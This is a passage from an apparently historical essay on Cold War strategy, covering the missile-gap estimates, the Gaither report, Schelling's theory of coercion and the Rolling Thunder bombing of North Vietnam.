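| 200 | Four per base | About 3 |
| 500 | Ten per base | 0.05 |

With four missiles, 46 of the 50 bases are untouched and about two of the other four survive. In February 1960, most US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 200 missiles by the middle of 1961, but the later count for that date was four. By the same formula, an attack with 200 missiles nearly disarms the United States, while an attack with four destroys about two bases.

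If American crews can get half their bombers into the air before the missiles land, half the force survives whether the Soviet Union fires 50 missiles or 5,000. Measures such as keeping crews on alert or hiding missiles in submarines are therefore useful across a wide range of estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Buying more missiles because the opponent is about to have more makes sense only if the opponent is actually building them.

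Wohlstetter's readers did not always distinguish between these two remedies. In February 1959 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* used his argument to call for deterrent strength that was "overwhelming — not marginal". Wohlstetter had shown that having many bombers was no protection if they could not survive, and the article concluded from this that the United States needed much more strength.

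### The panel and its bill

The Gaither report began as one of several studies that the National Security Council commissioned in April 1957 on whether the government should build shelters. Eisenhower had not asked for a new nuclear strategy. H. Rowan Gaither was a San Francisco lawyer who had helped set up RAND as an independent corporation. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that when he fell ill in September, Robert Sprague, who ran an electronics company, took over with the industrialist William Foster as his deputy.

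More than ninety people took part, including advisers and staff. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (Joint Committee on Defense Production, 1976) reprints the report and its roster. The roster includes the physicist Herbert York, who ran the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory; Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who later became Kennedy's science adviser; Paul Nitze, a former State Department official; and Richard Bissell of the CIA. RAND supplied the technical adviser, Edward Oliver, and the analyst Andrew Marshall. Frank Stanton, a broadcasting executive who later became RAND's chairman, sat on the advisory panel.

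The panel was asked to compare ways of protecting civilians, but it decided that preventing war would protect them best, so it gave SAC first priority. It told Eisenhower that a surprise attack during a calm period could catch SAC's bombers on the ground, and that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might make them "almost completely vulnerable under present programs". It warned that the risk would be "unacceptable" if the United States did not act at once.

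Its most urgent measures fell into two groups:

- **Protecting the bombers and missiles already planned.** The panel wanted crews on alert so that perhaps 500 aircraft could take off within the warning time. It also recommended better radar, more airfields, blast shelters for aircraft, hardened missile bases, and an earlier and larger force of Polaris submarines.
- **Adding missiles.** The initial force of ICBMs would rise from 80 to 600, and the force of shorter-range missiles based overseas from 60 to 240. The panel gave its reason in the heading: "to match Russia's expected early ICBM capability".

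These measures would cost $19 billion from 1959 to 1963. A further $25 billion would pay for air defences, fallout shelters and a defence against missiles. In 1961, the most expensive year, the whole programme would have added almost $12 billion to a defence budget of $38 billion.

The panel's reasoning about Soviet intentions was weaker than its reasoning about airfields. It wrote that it had found no evidence "to refute the conclusion that USSR intentions are expansionist", which assumes the conclusion unless there is evidence against it. The panel noticed that the Soviet Union had recently built few long-range jet bombers and seemed to have no way to refuel its medium bombers in flight. It inferred that the Soviets were probably accepting a few years of risk while they shifted their effort to missiles. That was possible, and partly right, but the panel was treating a shortage of bombers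 as evidence of missiles nobody had yet seen.

The Gaither report was more cautious than its later reputation suggests. The panel complained of "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and called for more intelligence. It stated that the United States could then make a decisive attack on the Soviet Union, and that Soviet bombers were as exposed to surprise as American ones. It also suggested that this might be the best time to negotiate. People who cited the report as proof of American weakness generally left out these points.

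### How York produced the missile numbers

The Gaither report warned that the Soviet Union would probably have a "significant" ICBM capability by 1959, but it did not give a number of missiles. Jacobsen (2015), in *The Pentagon's Brain*, traces the warning to an estimate by York and Wiesner that the Soviets would produce thousands of missiles within a few years. She quotes York admitting thirty years later that the estimate was "quite wrong". He knew only a little about the Soviet missile programme and nothing about Soviet industry, so he combined what he called "two dubious analytical procedures: worst-case analysis and mirror imaging".

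Worst-case analysis means assuming the most dangerous thing that the evidence doesn't rule out. Mirror imaging means assuming that the opponent works as you would. *This flawed government report triggered nuclear panic in Cold War* (Nye 2022), a popular account, describes how York and Wiesner combined the two. They started from the floor space of Soviet factories and assumed that most of it could go to rockets and that Soviet workers could build rockets as efficiently as Americans. Nye's article contains errors elsewhere, but its account of the method agrees with York's own description. Each assumption raises the estimate, and the errors multiply. If the Soviets gave a fifth of the assumed space to rockets and worked half as efficiently, the true output would be a tenth of the estimate.

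Wiesner remembered it differently. In a 1986 interview (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he said the panel asked the CIA when the Soviets could have an operational force, and the CIA answered with a figure of several hundred or more "if they wanted to". The two accounts may describe different stages of the work. In both, the number was an upper limit on what the Soviet Union could do, and the panel based its timetable on "assumed Russian programs".

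Secrecy kept better evidence from most of the panel. Jacobsen writes that Bissell was the only member who knew what the U-2 flights had photographed. York confirmed in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that he had not known about the U-2 while he served. He changed his mind about the Soviet force after he moved to the Pentagon in 1958 and saw more intelligence. He later told the National Security Archive that the report had been "a quick study by a lot of bright people" who had very little real expertise on the Soviet Union, and that Eisenhower had been right to think it was an over-reaction.

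York's verdict matters because he had no need to volunteer it. But it covers the estimate and the size of the response, and doesn't settle the panel's worry about SAC. Wiesner recalled in another of his 1986 interviews that he and several colleagues had visited SAC and concluded that it would be lucky to get a dozen armed and crewed bombers off the ground in the first several hours of a war. Sprague put this to General Curtis LeMay, who had built up SAC. LeMay agreed, but said that his intelligence would tell him when the Soviets were preparing to attack, and that he would hit them first. When Sprague objected that this was not the president's policy, LeMay replied that his job was to make it possible for the president to change that policy.

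Wiesner said he would not swear to the exact words. If he was roughly right, the conversation shows why a vulnerable force is dangerous even when the other side has few missiles. A commander whose force could not survive an attack has a reason to attack first, on a warning that may be false.

### Eisenhower's answer and the leak

The National Security Council heard the report on 7 November 1957, four days after the launch of the second Sputnik. Eisenhower was unenthusiastic. Wiesner remembered him saying that the country could not have this kind of war because there weren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, objected that the Soviets would see a large shelter programme as preparation for war and that it would frighten allies without shelters. York recalled that Eisenhower also thought overspending could harm American security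 as much as underspending. In January 1958 Eisenhower approved a series of follow-up reports on defences, retaliatory forces and shelters, which committed him to little.

Eisenhower also tried to keep the report secret, without much success. Foster spoke at a confidential briefing for business leaders on 21 November (Livingston and Foster 1958, *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise*). In December the *Washington Post* described the report's contents in an article headlined "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival" (cited by the Arms Control Association). Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, wanted the government to publish the report, but Eisenhower refused.

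Secrecy now worked against the president. The public had heard that a panel of eminent men thought the country was in danger, but could not read the panel's doubts about its own evidence. Eisenhower also could not reveal that he had aerial photographs. The government did not release the report until January 1973, after The New York Times appealed to a review committee chaired by Eisenhower's son John.

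The Gaither report can be partly defended on the grounds that the panel's job was to consider the worst case. An essay in the Army War College's War Room treats the report as a model of worst-case planning, with the method's strengths and weaknesses, and calls such planning necessary. But the panel also recommended 600 American missiles to match the force it expected the Soviets to have, and a government that buys weapons for the worst case has started to treat it as a forecast.

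### Ellsberg on working for an illusion

Daniel Ellsberg joined this effort at RAND as a young economist. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he wrote that he had believed the country was "again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*). He describes working seventy-hour weeks in his first summer. Neither he nor Alain Enthoven joined RAND's generous pension plan, because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

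When Ellsberg learned in 1961 how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had, he concluded that the fear had been an illusion that had invalidated nearly all the classified studies he had read or worked on. He also questioned the view, which he and his colleagues had held, that the Soviet leadership was bent on world conquest. By his account, the years from 1959 to 1962 were the only time when the Soviet Union might have built enough missiles to disarm SAC. A leadership with that aim would have tried, but Khrushchev passed up the chance and bluffed instead.

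I think this inference is right about a planned surprise attack but too broad if it is meant to cover Soviet ambitions generally. The first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon, and a hostile government could sensibly have waited for a better one. Khrushchev was also using his imaginary missiles to pressure the West over Berlin, which a government content with its position would not have done. The evidence of 1961 did undermine the belief that the Soviets would seize any opportunity to strike first. RAND's work on vulnerable bombers assumed only that such an attack was possible, but it seemed urgent because the attack was thought likely.

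The word "invalidated" also needs some care, because the table of 50 bases is correct whether there were four missiles or 500. The failure was in the advice that was right only for cases near the bottom of the table.

### A thousand Minutemen

The scare had its clearest effect on American weapons after officials had stopped believing in it. Wiesner and Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, told Kennedy soon after his inauguration that there was strong evidence against a missile gap. An official who had entered the Pentagon with McNamara told WGBH that by February or March 1961 they had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. Yet McNamara later asked for 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

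Wiesner had wanted to keep what he called the Eisenhower limit of 200 missiles, and he and Kaysen later settled on 400. When they argued with McNamara in front of Kennedy, McNamara said that after all the talk of a missile gap he could not ask Congress for fewer than 1,000 "and not get murdered", and Kennedy accepted this. The Air Force was asking for far more than 1,000, and the Joint Chiefs for a number in between, so McNamara could regard his figure as restrained even though Wiesner thought it was 600 too high.

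York gave a less political explanation for the figure. In the early 1950s the United States had about 2,000 strategic bombers, so planners wanted a missile force of comparable size. A hundred missiles seemed too few, and the 10,000 that some people proposed were too expensive. Plans from 1952 and 1953 already called for 1,000. After all the systems analysis of the following decade, he said, "we ended up with the same number we started with".

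If York is right, the missile gap did not create the figure of 1,000. It may still have decided the outcome, because Kennedy would have found 400 missiles easier to defend without it. By Wiesner's account, the scare led to as many as 600 extra missiles, or 800 if the comparison is with the Eisenhower limit. This is one participant's memory, 25 years later, of an argument he lost, and the Air Force would have fought for a large force anyway. But his account suggests that experts who raise an alarm cannot count on ending its effects by correcting their estimate. By 1961, politicians had campaigned on the gap and voters had heard about it for three years.

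### The Gilpatric speech and the Soviet response

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, made the new estimate's implications public in a speech at Hot Springs, Virginia. He said that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver in a first strike. The United States therefore passed Wohlstetter's test, which was how much force would be left after an attack. Gilpatric later said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986) that the speech was related to the Berlin crisis and to discussions with NATO allies.

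Critics say that the speech humiliated Khrushchev just as he was backing down. Four days earlier, at a Communist Party congress in Moscow, he had withdrawn his deadline for a settlement over Berlin. In the same address he had announced the nuclear test that the Soviet Union carried out on 30 October, with the largest bomb ever exploded. The test therefore could not have been his reply to the speech, although some accounts treat it as one.

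A link to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is more plausible. Once the Americans had shown that they knew how few ICBMs he had, Khrushchev could no longer bluff, but he could quickly threaten the United States by putting medium-range missiles in Cuba. Wiesner thought the Soviets might have trusted a few such missiles more than their clumsy ICBMs, or might have feared an American invasion of Cuba, but he did not know which. Even if the speech contributed to the crisis, the weakness it exposed was real. Its effects are therefore hard to blame on the false estimate, except that years of exaggeration had made the truth more embarrassing.

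The American missile build-up may also have spurred the Soviet one. Wiesner said the Soviets "had the right to be frightened" by the build-up under Kennedy. In March 1963, US agencies judged that Soviet leaders were not trying to match American numbers but were far from willing to accept inferiority (*National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, published by the State Department). A later estimate, also published by the State Department, put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 ICBM launchers in mid-1964 and 250 to 350 a year later. The increase could have been a reaction to the American build-up. But almost all of these launchers were for second-generation missiles, so the Soviet government may instead have always meant to build in quantity once it had a good missile.

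### Whether the scare brought ICBMs forward

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the American crash programme was unnecessary and "hastened the advent of ICBMs", so that a president now has only minutes to respond to a warning. Some who make this argument estimate that the programme brought the missiles forward by about five years, reasoning that the United States could have waited until the Soviet Union began to deploy them in quantity.

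The dates don't support the five-year figure for the weapon itself. York served on the committee, led by the mathematician John von Neumann, that pushed for an ICBM in the early 1950s. He gave three reasons for its decision: the Soviets were working on ICBMs, Soviet air defences might one day stop bombers, and new engines, guidance and lighter hydrogen bombs were making the missile possible. The last two reasons would have applied even without a missile gap. By the time the Gaither panel met, the United States was developing Atlas, Titan and Polaris and had plans for an initial force of 80 ICBMs. The first ICBM site was ready in 1959, as the panel had expected.

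Outside experts probably did hasten the ICBM, but they did so several years before the missile gap. Wiesner recalled that Air Force leaders had been slow to take missiles seriously. He said one general complained that a missile, unlike a pilot, had no loyalty. Von Neumann's committee helped overcome this resistance.

Wohlstetter complained at the start of his 1958 paper that the shock of Sputnik had produced only "a slight increase in the schedule of bomber and ballistic missile production". He had a reason to play down the response, since he was asking for more. But the congressional committee that reprinted the Gaither report in 1976, though hostile to the report, agreed that its immediate effect under Eisenhower had been slight. The scare seems to have affected how many missiles the United States bought under Kennedy more than when it got its first one.

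Polaris is the best example of a weapon that came early. Under the plans the Gaither panel saw, the first submarine would be ready in 1963, and the panel asked for it at least a year sooner. The first one went on patrol in November 1960, at least two years ahead of those plans. Sputnik and the Navy's own ambitions were also reasons to hurry, so nobody can say how much the panel sped up the program.

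The main argument in the analysts' defence is that if fear of a surprise attack sped up any weapon, it sped up Polaris, the submarine missile that was the hardest weapon to destroy in such an attack. *Promise and Power*, Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara, credits RAND's work on vulnerable bombers with persuading Kennedy and McNamara to speed up Polaris again in 1961. York gave RAND less credit. He said that people had worried since 1950 about SAC being caught on the ground, and that the Navy went looking for a submarine missile partly because the Air Force was taking over the nuclear mission. RAND's analysts gave politicians a good reason to prefer Polaris to more bombers, though they did not invent it.

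The other protective measures created a danger that the defenders tend to overlook. The panel wanted SAC able to launch its bombers within 7 to 22 minutes of a warning. Crews that react so quickly are harder to catch on the ground, but their commanders have less time to find out whether the warning is real. Bombers can be called back after takeoff, which limits the danger, but a government that plans to fire its missiles before the enemy's arrive has to make an irreversible decision in those same few minutes. Submarines and hardened silos avoid this problem because they let a president wait before deciding whether to fire.

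## Coercive bargaining theory and the bombing of North Vietnam

From March 1965 to the autumn of 1968, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam to make its leaders give up the war in the South. The bombing started lightly and grew in steps, with pauses to let the government in Hanoi respond, but Hanoi kept fighting. The campaign resembled the kind of coercion Thomas Schelling had theorized about at RAND and Harvard, and one of his friends helped plan the bombing. Some critics therefore hold Schelling partly responsible for the war. That is a more serious charge than any RAND's strategists face over the missile gap.

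### The power to hurt

Wohlstetter had asked how to stop an enemy from attacking, and Schelling also asked how to make an enemy do something it didn't want to do. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he treated most conflicts as bargaining, because the two sides have different goals but both want to avoid the worst outcomes. Two countries fighting over a province may both prefer a settlement to the destruction of their cities. They can also bargain without talking, for instance by each holding back a certain weapon as long as the other does. Such a war ends, in Schelling's words as Military Strategy Magazine quotes them, when "someone makes a final, sufficient concession".

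In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished coercion from what he called brute force. A country uses brute force when it drives an enemy out of a valley, and coercion when it hurts or threatens him until he chooses to leave. Schelling's example was the US Army's wars against the Comanche. Hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding some villages to make other Comanche behave was coercion, although the suffering might look much the same. Biddle stresses in *Coercion Theory* that a coerced enemy still decides whether to give in, so even a very strong country can fail at coercion.

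Deterrence is one form of coercion. Schelling invented the word "compellence" for the other, using threats or harm to make an opponent act or stop something already under way. A government can deter by announcing a threat and waiting, but to compel, it usually has to start the punishment and continue until the opponent complies, so it also has to decide how long to wait for compliance.

Schelling thought that fear of future harm gives more leverage than harm already done. The power to hurt, he wrote, "is most successful when it is held in reserve". In his clearest case, a kidnapper who kills his hostage has nothing left to trade. Similarly, a bomber force that has destroyed a city can no longer threaten it.

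Military Strategy Magazine lists the conditions that Schelling thought coercion had to meet:

- The dispute must leave room for a settlement, so one side's gain can't simply be the other's loss.
- The threatened harm must make refusing clearly worse than complying.
- The opponent must believe the threat.
- The opponent must also believe that the harm will stop if he complies.
- He must know what to do and have a definite but sufficient time to do it.

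### When a threat should work

A simple condition captures most of this logic. A government keeps fighting as long as

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is its chance of winning, *V* is how much more it values winning than giving in, and *C* is the further pain it expects if it fights on, beyond what it would suffer after giving in. The political scientist Robert Pape used a similar condition in *Bombing to Win* (1996), his study of coercive bombing.

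Suppose a government values victory at 100 and has a 60% chance of winning, so fighting on is worth 60 to it. It also thinks there is a 70% chance that its enemy will inflict further pain, which it rates at 100 on the same scale. The expected pain of 70 exceeds the expected gain of 60, so the government should give in.

The comparison leaves out the pain the government has already suffered, because giving in will not undo it. Past bombing matters only as a sign of what is coming, and a great deal of it can weaken the threat, since an enemy who has already destroyed four-fifths of what he could can threaten only 20 more. The threat also depends on a believable promise to stop. If the government expects to suffer 50 even after it gives in, fighting on adds only 20 to its suffering, and it should fight on.

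| Situation | Chance × value of winning | Further pain expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting case | 60% × 100 = 60 | 70% × 100 = 70 | Gives in |
| It doubts the threat | 60% × 100 = 60 | 30% × 100 = 30 | Fights on |
| The enemy has little left to destroy | 60% × 100 = 60 | 100% × 20 = 20 | Fights on |
| It values victory three times as much | 60% × 300 = 180 | 100% × 100 = 100 | Fights on |
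| It values victory that much but is losing on the battlefield | 20% × 300 = 60 | 70% × 100 = 70 | Gives in |

Governments can't measure these quantities, and leaders often fight on so that the dead will not have died for nothing. But the condition helps clarify the debate over why the bombing of North Vietnam failed, which is mostly about which quantity explains the failure. Officers who wanted heavier bombing think Hanoi doubted the threat. Their opponents think Hanoi wanted victory so much, and needed its own factories and railways so little to achieve it, that even a fully believable threat would have failed.

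### Planning the pressure, 1964

In November 1963 South Vietnamese generals overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem, who was murdered in the coup. South Vietnam had seven governments in 1964, according to Kort's *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968* (2017), and its army lost ground to the Viet Cong, the Communist insurgents in the South. North Vietnam sent more of its own troops and modern weapons down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a supply route that ran mostly through Laos. Lyndon Johnson, who had become president after Kennedy's assassination, did not want to lose South Vietnam, but he also did not want a large war before the November 1964 election, or afterwards, when it might endanger his social reforms.

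Defense Secretary Robert McNamara offered President Johnson graduated pressure, which means raising military force in steps, with the threat of more, to obtain concessions. On 22 May 1964 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told Johnson that John McNaughton was preparing a plan for graduated action against the North. Bundy wrote that the plan's theory was to "strike to hurt but not to destroy", so that Hanoi would change its mind about the South, which is a concise summary of Schelling's idea of coercion.

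McNaughton had taught law at Harvard and became McNamara's closest aide on Vietnam. He and Schelling had been friends since they worked on the Marshall Plan in Paris. *Tempered by war* (Basha i Novosejt and McNulty, 2023) uses his diaries to show that he had more doubts in private than his official papers suggest. It describes him as very loyal to McNamara and as arguing for policies more aggressive than he would have chosen himself.

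In August 1964 an American destroyer and North Vietnamese boats fought in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later the Navy reported a second attack, which historians now think never happened. McNaughton pressed for better evidence. He had commanded the gun crew of a merchant ship in an Atlantic convoy during the Second World War, and after a night of submarine attacks in March 1943 he could not tell whether his ship had rammed a submarine or felt an explosion elsewhere. Johnson nevertheless ordered air strikes in response to the reported attack, and Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia.

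Early in September McNaughton wrote a plan of action, later printed in the Pentagon Papers, that reads much like *The Strategy of Conflict*. It called for American moves that would cause growing apprehension in Hanoi, with Washington controlling the pace and able to stop at any time. But the plan went beyond sending signals, because McNaughton also wanted moves that were likely to provoke a North Vietnamese military response and so give the United States grounds to escalate.

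Officials also tested the idea in war games. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's war games agency, which had sponsored some of Schelling's games in 1961, ran two games about Vietnam in April and September 1964, SIGMA I and SIGMA II. One team of Americans played Hanoi and another played Washington. When the Washington team bombed North Vietnam, the Hanoi team stepped up the war in the South instead of giving in, and the Washington team ended up sending ground troops. Senior officials therefore had a specific warning, six months before the campaign began, that bombing might lead to a ground war instead of replacing one. The games couldn't prove much about how North Vietnam would act, though, because the people playing it were guessing at what its leaders wanted.

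The Joint Chiefs wanted to hit much harder. In January 1964 they had urged McNamara to aim for victory, bomb the North and mine its ports. They later drew up a plan for a rapid attack on 94 targets, as *The Limits of Air Power* recounts. On 1 November General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, told McNamara that most of them thought the United States should leave Vietnam if it would not take stronger action. Johnson's civilian advisers preferred pressure in phases.

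In February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku. Bundy, who was in South Vietnam at the time, recommended a policy of "sustained reprisal" against the North. He told Johnson he could not estimate the odds of success, which might be anywhere between 25% and 75%. He wrote that the policy would be worth trying even if it failed, partly because it would answer the charge that the United States had not done all it could.

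### Rolling Thunder

The sustained bombing campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, began on 2 March 1965. Its two main aims were to punish Hanoi for supporting the insurgency until it agreed to negotiate, and to cut the flow of men and supplies to the South. Officials also hoped the bombing would sustain South Vietnamese morale. The two main aims conflicted because cutting supplies called for destroying the most important railways, ports and depots as quickly as possible, but bargaining called for sparing some of them so that Hanoi still had something to lose.

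Johnson and McNamara closely controlled the choice of targets from Washington and approved more of them in stages. On 30 July 1965 McNamara explained the reasoning to Johnson, and it closely matched Schelling's. He thought the pressure on Hanoi depended on a credible threat of future destruction, which Hanoi could avoid by agreeing to negotiate, rather than on how heavily the United States was bombing at the time.

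On 13 May, about ten weeks into the campaign, the United States stopped bombing for five days to see whether Hanoi would respond, but it did not. Cooper's *When Narratives Clash* retells an account by Townsend Hoopes, then a Pentagon official, in which Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, compared the pause to a telephone call that Hanoi had failed to answer. Hoopes remarked that Rusk never explained why the Americans had not let the phone ring a little longer, since the North Vietnamese might have been in the basement sheltering from earlier raids.

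Cooper thinks a longer pause would have made no difference, because the bombing had not given Hanoi a strong reason to respond. The pause was also a poor test, because Hanoi's silence could have meant that it rejected the terms, distrusted the offer, or expected the Americans to tire first. The Johnson administration could not tell which, and each would have called for a different reply. Kort counts seven major bombing halts over the whole campaign, plus smaller ones.

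The first American combat troops, Marines sent to guard the airfield at Da Nang, arrived within days of the first Rolling Thunder raids. Some officials seem to have thought that a small force would also put pressure on Hanoi. When Hanoi did not respond, Johnson sent more troops. Players in the SIGMA games had experienced roughly the same move from bombing to ground troops.

American, South Vietnamese and allied aircraft dropped about eight million tons of bombs on Indochina during the war. Kort puts the tonnage dropped on North Vietnam at about 880,000, while Clodfelter (2015) gives a round figure of a million. Both totals include later campaigns under President Richard Nixon. About four million tons fell on South Vietnam, the country the United States was defending. A reader who knows only the debate about coercion could easily think the North was the main target.

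By 1966 McNamara and most of his civilian colleagues had concluded that bombing the North was a "side show" of minor military importance, and the commander in South Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, called it largely irrelevant. The bombing went on for two more years, until Johnson ended it on 31 October 1968, just before the presidential election. Historians who agree on little else about Vietnam agree that the bombing failed to force Hanoi to settle or to stop enough of the men and supplies going south.

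### Why the bombing failed

Pape, quoted by Cooper, concluded that North Vietnam in the Johnson years was "essentially immune to coercion with air power". The Viet Cong did most of the fighting in the South. They attacked infrequently and needed few outside supplies, so bombing the North's railways did little to reduce their chances of success. The North Vietnamese also repaired damage quickly, and their heavy weapons came from Soviet factories that American aircraft could not attack.

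In *Air Power and Limited War*, a dissertation he wrote while an Air Force officer, Clodfelter (1987) reaches a similar conclusion. He distinguishes aims that a government can achieve by using force from aims that it can achieve only by limiting force. Johnson needed to use force to secure an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam, but he also needed to limit it to keep China and the Soviet Union out of the war. Clodfelter traces the political controls on the bombing to the tension between these aims. He also blames civilian leaders who could not agree on the campaign's purpose, inefficient military management, and monsoons that hampered flying for half of each year.

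Clodfelter also blames Air Force commanders, who believed that destroying a country's vital industries would destroy its ability and will to fight. They had formed this belief in the 1930s and tested it on Germany and Japan. But North Vietnam was a farming country with little industry, and its allies supplied its weapons, so its factories would have been the wrong target even if commanders had been allowed to bomb all of them.

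Many officers, and the historians Kort calls revisionists, think that Rolling Thunder could have worked if Washington had allowed a faster and heavier attack. On their account, gradual escalation gave the North Vietnamese time to build air defences, disperse their stores and get used to the bombing, and showed them that the Americans were afraid to go further. Contrary to the usual argument about industry, C. Dale Walton, whom Kort cites, argues that North Vietnam was vulnerable because it made so few weapons and depended on imports. By his figures, the Soviet Union eventually supplied about 80% of these imports. Mining the port of Haiphong would have cut off most of this supply, and attacks on railways and roads would have reduced what China could send.

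This argument has some force against the claim that the North had nothing worth bombing, but it is weaker on timing. Clodfelter thinks that until 1968 the war in the South remained a guerrilla war that needed few outside supplies. If so, an American blockade would have hurt North Vietnam without quickly weakening the forces winning in the South. Kort replies that regular North Vietnamese units, which needed far more supplies, were already moving south in 1964. The dispute is partly about how much of the fighting those units were doing in 1965, and their share changed over the course of the campaign.

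In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with a conventional army. Nixon ordered two heavy bombing campaigns that year, Linebacker I and II, which helped him get a settlement. Supporters of heavy bombing see this as proof that it would have worked earlier. Clodfelter disagrees. An invading army with tanks needs fuel and ammunition every day, so bombing its supplies reduced its chance of winning. Nixon had also improved relations with China and the Soviet Union, which lowered the risk of a wider war, and he had better bombs and better weather. Above all, he was asking for less. He wanted to withdraw American troops without an immediate Communist takeover, so Hanoi could agree and still expect to win later. In terms of the condition above, both the value of fighting on and the chance of success had fallen.

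Huggins (2000), in *Airpower and Gradual Escalation*, questions the military's view on different grounds. Huggins, an Air Force major, noticed that NATO had bombed Yugoslavia in gradual steps in 1999 and that Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, had given in. If gradual escalation can succeed, something else must have contributed to its failure in Vietnam, and Huggins points to the Cold War setting and American mistakes. The Yugoslav case counts against the belief that gradualism always fails, but one success is weak evidence, and according to Military Strategy Magazine it is still unclear what finally persuaded Milosevic.

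The stronger explanation is that Hanoi cared too much about the outcome to give in. Its leaders wanted to unite the country under their rule, while the Americans had less at stake. In March 1965 McNaughton put percentages on American aims in South Vietnam: 70% to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20% to keep the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% to let its people live better and more freely. He did not explain how he arrived at these figures, and they amount to a ranking. But a government that fights mainly for its reputation will sacrifice only so much. Biddle argues that North Vietnam coerced the United States by making victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept.

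Schelling later said of the Viet Cong that "they weren't rational", because the Americans had failed to convince them that the United States could bear more pain. His own theory can explain why they kept fighting without assuming they were irrational. A movement that values victory at 300, and expects further fighting to bring pain of 100 on the same scale, is right to continue if its chance of winning is better than one in three. The Americans may have misjudged how much the Viet Cong valued victory. Strategists can protect a theory of coercion from almost any failure by calling the opponent irrational afterwards, but they learn nothing about the opponent by doing so.

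A bombing campaign may also have no single opponent to persuade. *Schelling*, a 2005 post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, objects that bombing sends a message to many people in a government at once and can strengthen some against others. It argues that critics exaggerate Schelling's part in the war, but that he was wrong to expect force to send clear messages. An American official might destroy a quarter of a city and spare the rest to show restraint, while its residents notice only the destruction.

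### McNaughton's visit to Schelling

The main account of Schelling's personal role comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan, who published it in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) and again in Slate when Schelling won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Kaplan writes in the opening of the Slate article, as reproduced in History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, that Johnson and McNamara "adopted Schelling's concept" when they looked in early 1964 for ways to increase the pressure on North Vietnam.

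According to Kaplan, McNaughton then asked his friend Schelling what the United States could ask Hanoi to stop doing. It had to be something that Hanoi would be willing to stop, that the Americans could soon confirm had stopped, and that Hanoi could not resume as soon as the bombing ended. The two men discussed this for more than an hour without finding an answer. Schelling did advise that the bombing should not last more than a few weeks, because if it had not worked by then, it was not going to.

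If this account is accurate, it reflects both well and badly on Schelling. He gave the campaign a stopping rule, and the officials who ran it ignored the rule for more than three years. His advice also fits his published theory, which required a definite demand and a deadline, and Rolling Thunder had neither. Hanoi could reduce the flow of men along a jungle trail without the Americans noticing, then increase it again the following month. On the other hand, Schelling apparently saw that nobody could name a suitable demand. That was a good reason to advise against the bombing altogether, but Kaplan does not report that he did.

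Sent makes a broader case against Schelling. He had turned down a Pentagon job in the winter of 1960–61, recommended McNaughton for it and promised to advise him on weapons and strategy. She writes that Bundy later asked Schelling and McNaughton to develop a gradual approach, and she describes Rolling Thunder as "inspired by Schelling". In 1968, when the failure was plain, Schelling testified to the Senate on the Johnson administration's behalf about the use of rational policy tools in the Defense Department. He stopped advising the government in 1970 in protest at the invasion of Cambodia. Sent contrasts him with McNamara and Ellsberg and complains that he never apologised for his part in Vietnam.

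Sent relies on Kaplan's 1983 book for the central meeting, so her account does not independently confirm his. Kaplan's Slate article dates the start of the search for a new strategy to early 1964, while Sent places the consultation in the planning after the Gulf of Tonkin incident in August. She also reports the deadline twice, once as advice to McNaughton to stop within a few weeks and once as advice to McNamara to allow three weeks. These discrepancies are small, but they matter because so much depends on one private conversation.

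Schelling later said that his theories had never directly influenced American Cold War policy. Military Strategy Magazine notes that his biographer Robert Dodge vigorously disputes Kaplan's account in *The Strategist* (2006). The magazine itself says that the extent of Schelling's involvement remains unclear, but that his ideas presumably shaped what McNaughton expected from the bombing. Basha i Novosejt and McNulty go somewhat further, concluding that McNaughton turned to Schelling's ideas rather than the military's when he faced the problem of Vietnam.

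*Arms and Influence*, which sets out compellence in full, appeared in 1966, a year after the bombing began, so nobody could have designed the campaign from the published book. But *The Strategy of Conflict* had been available since 1960, and McNaughton could hear the rest from Schelling in person. Schelling's denial is narrower than it looks, because a friend can influence policy without any official adopting a theory.

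### Other reasons to escalate slowly

Johnson had reasons to escalate slowly that did not depend on Schelling. The most important was China. Chinese troops had entered the Korean War in 1950 when American forces advanced towards the Chinese border, and Johnson feared that a heavy attack on North Vietnam would bring them in again, perhaps with Soviet support. This fear would have led him to limit the bombing even if nobody had written about signals. According to *To Hanoi and Back*, an Air Force history, it kept heavy B-52 bombers almost entirely away from the North for much of the war.

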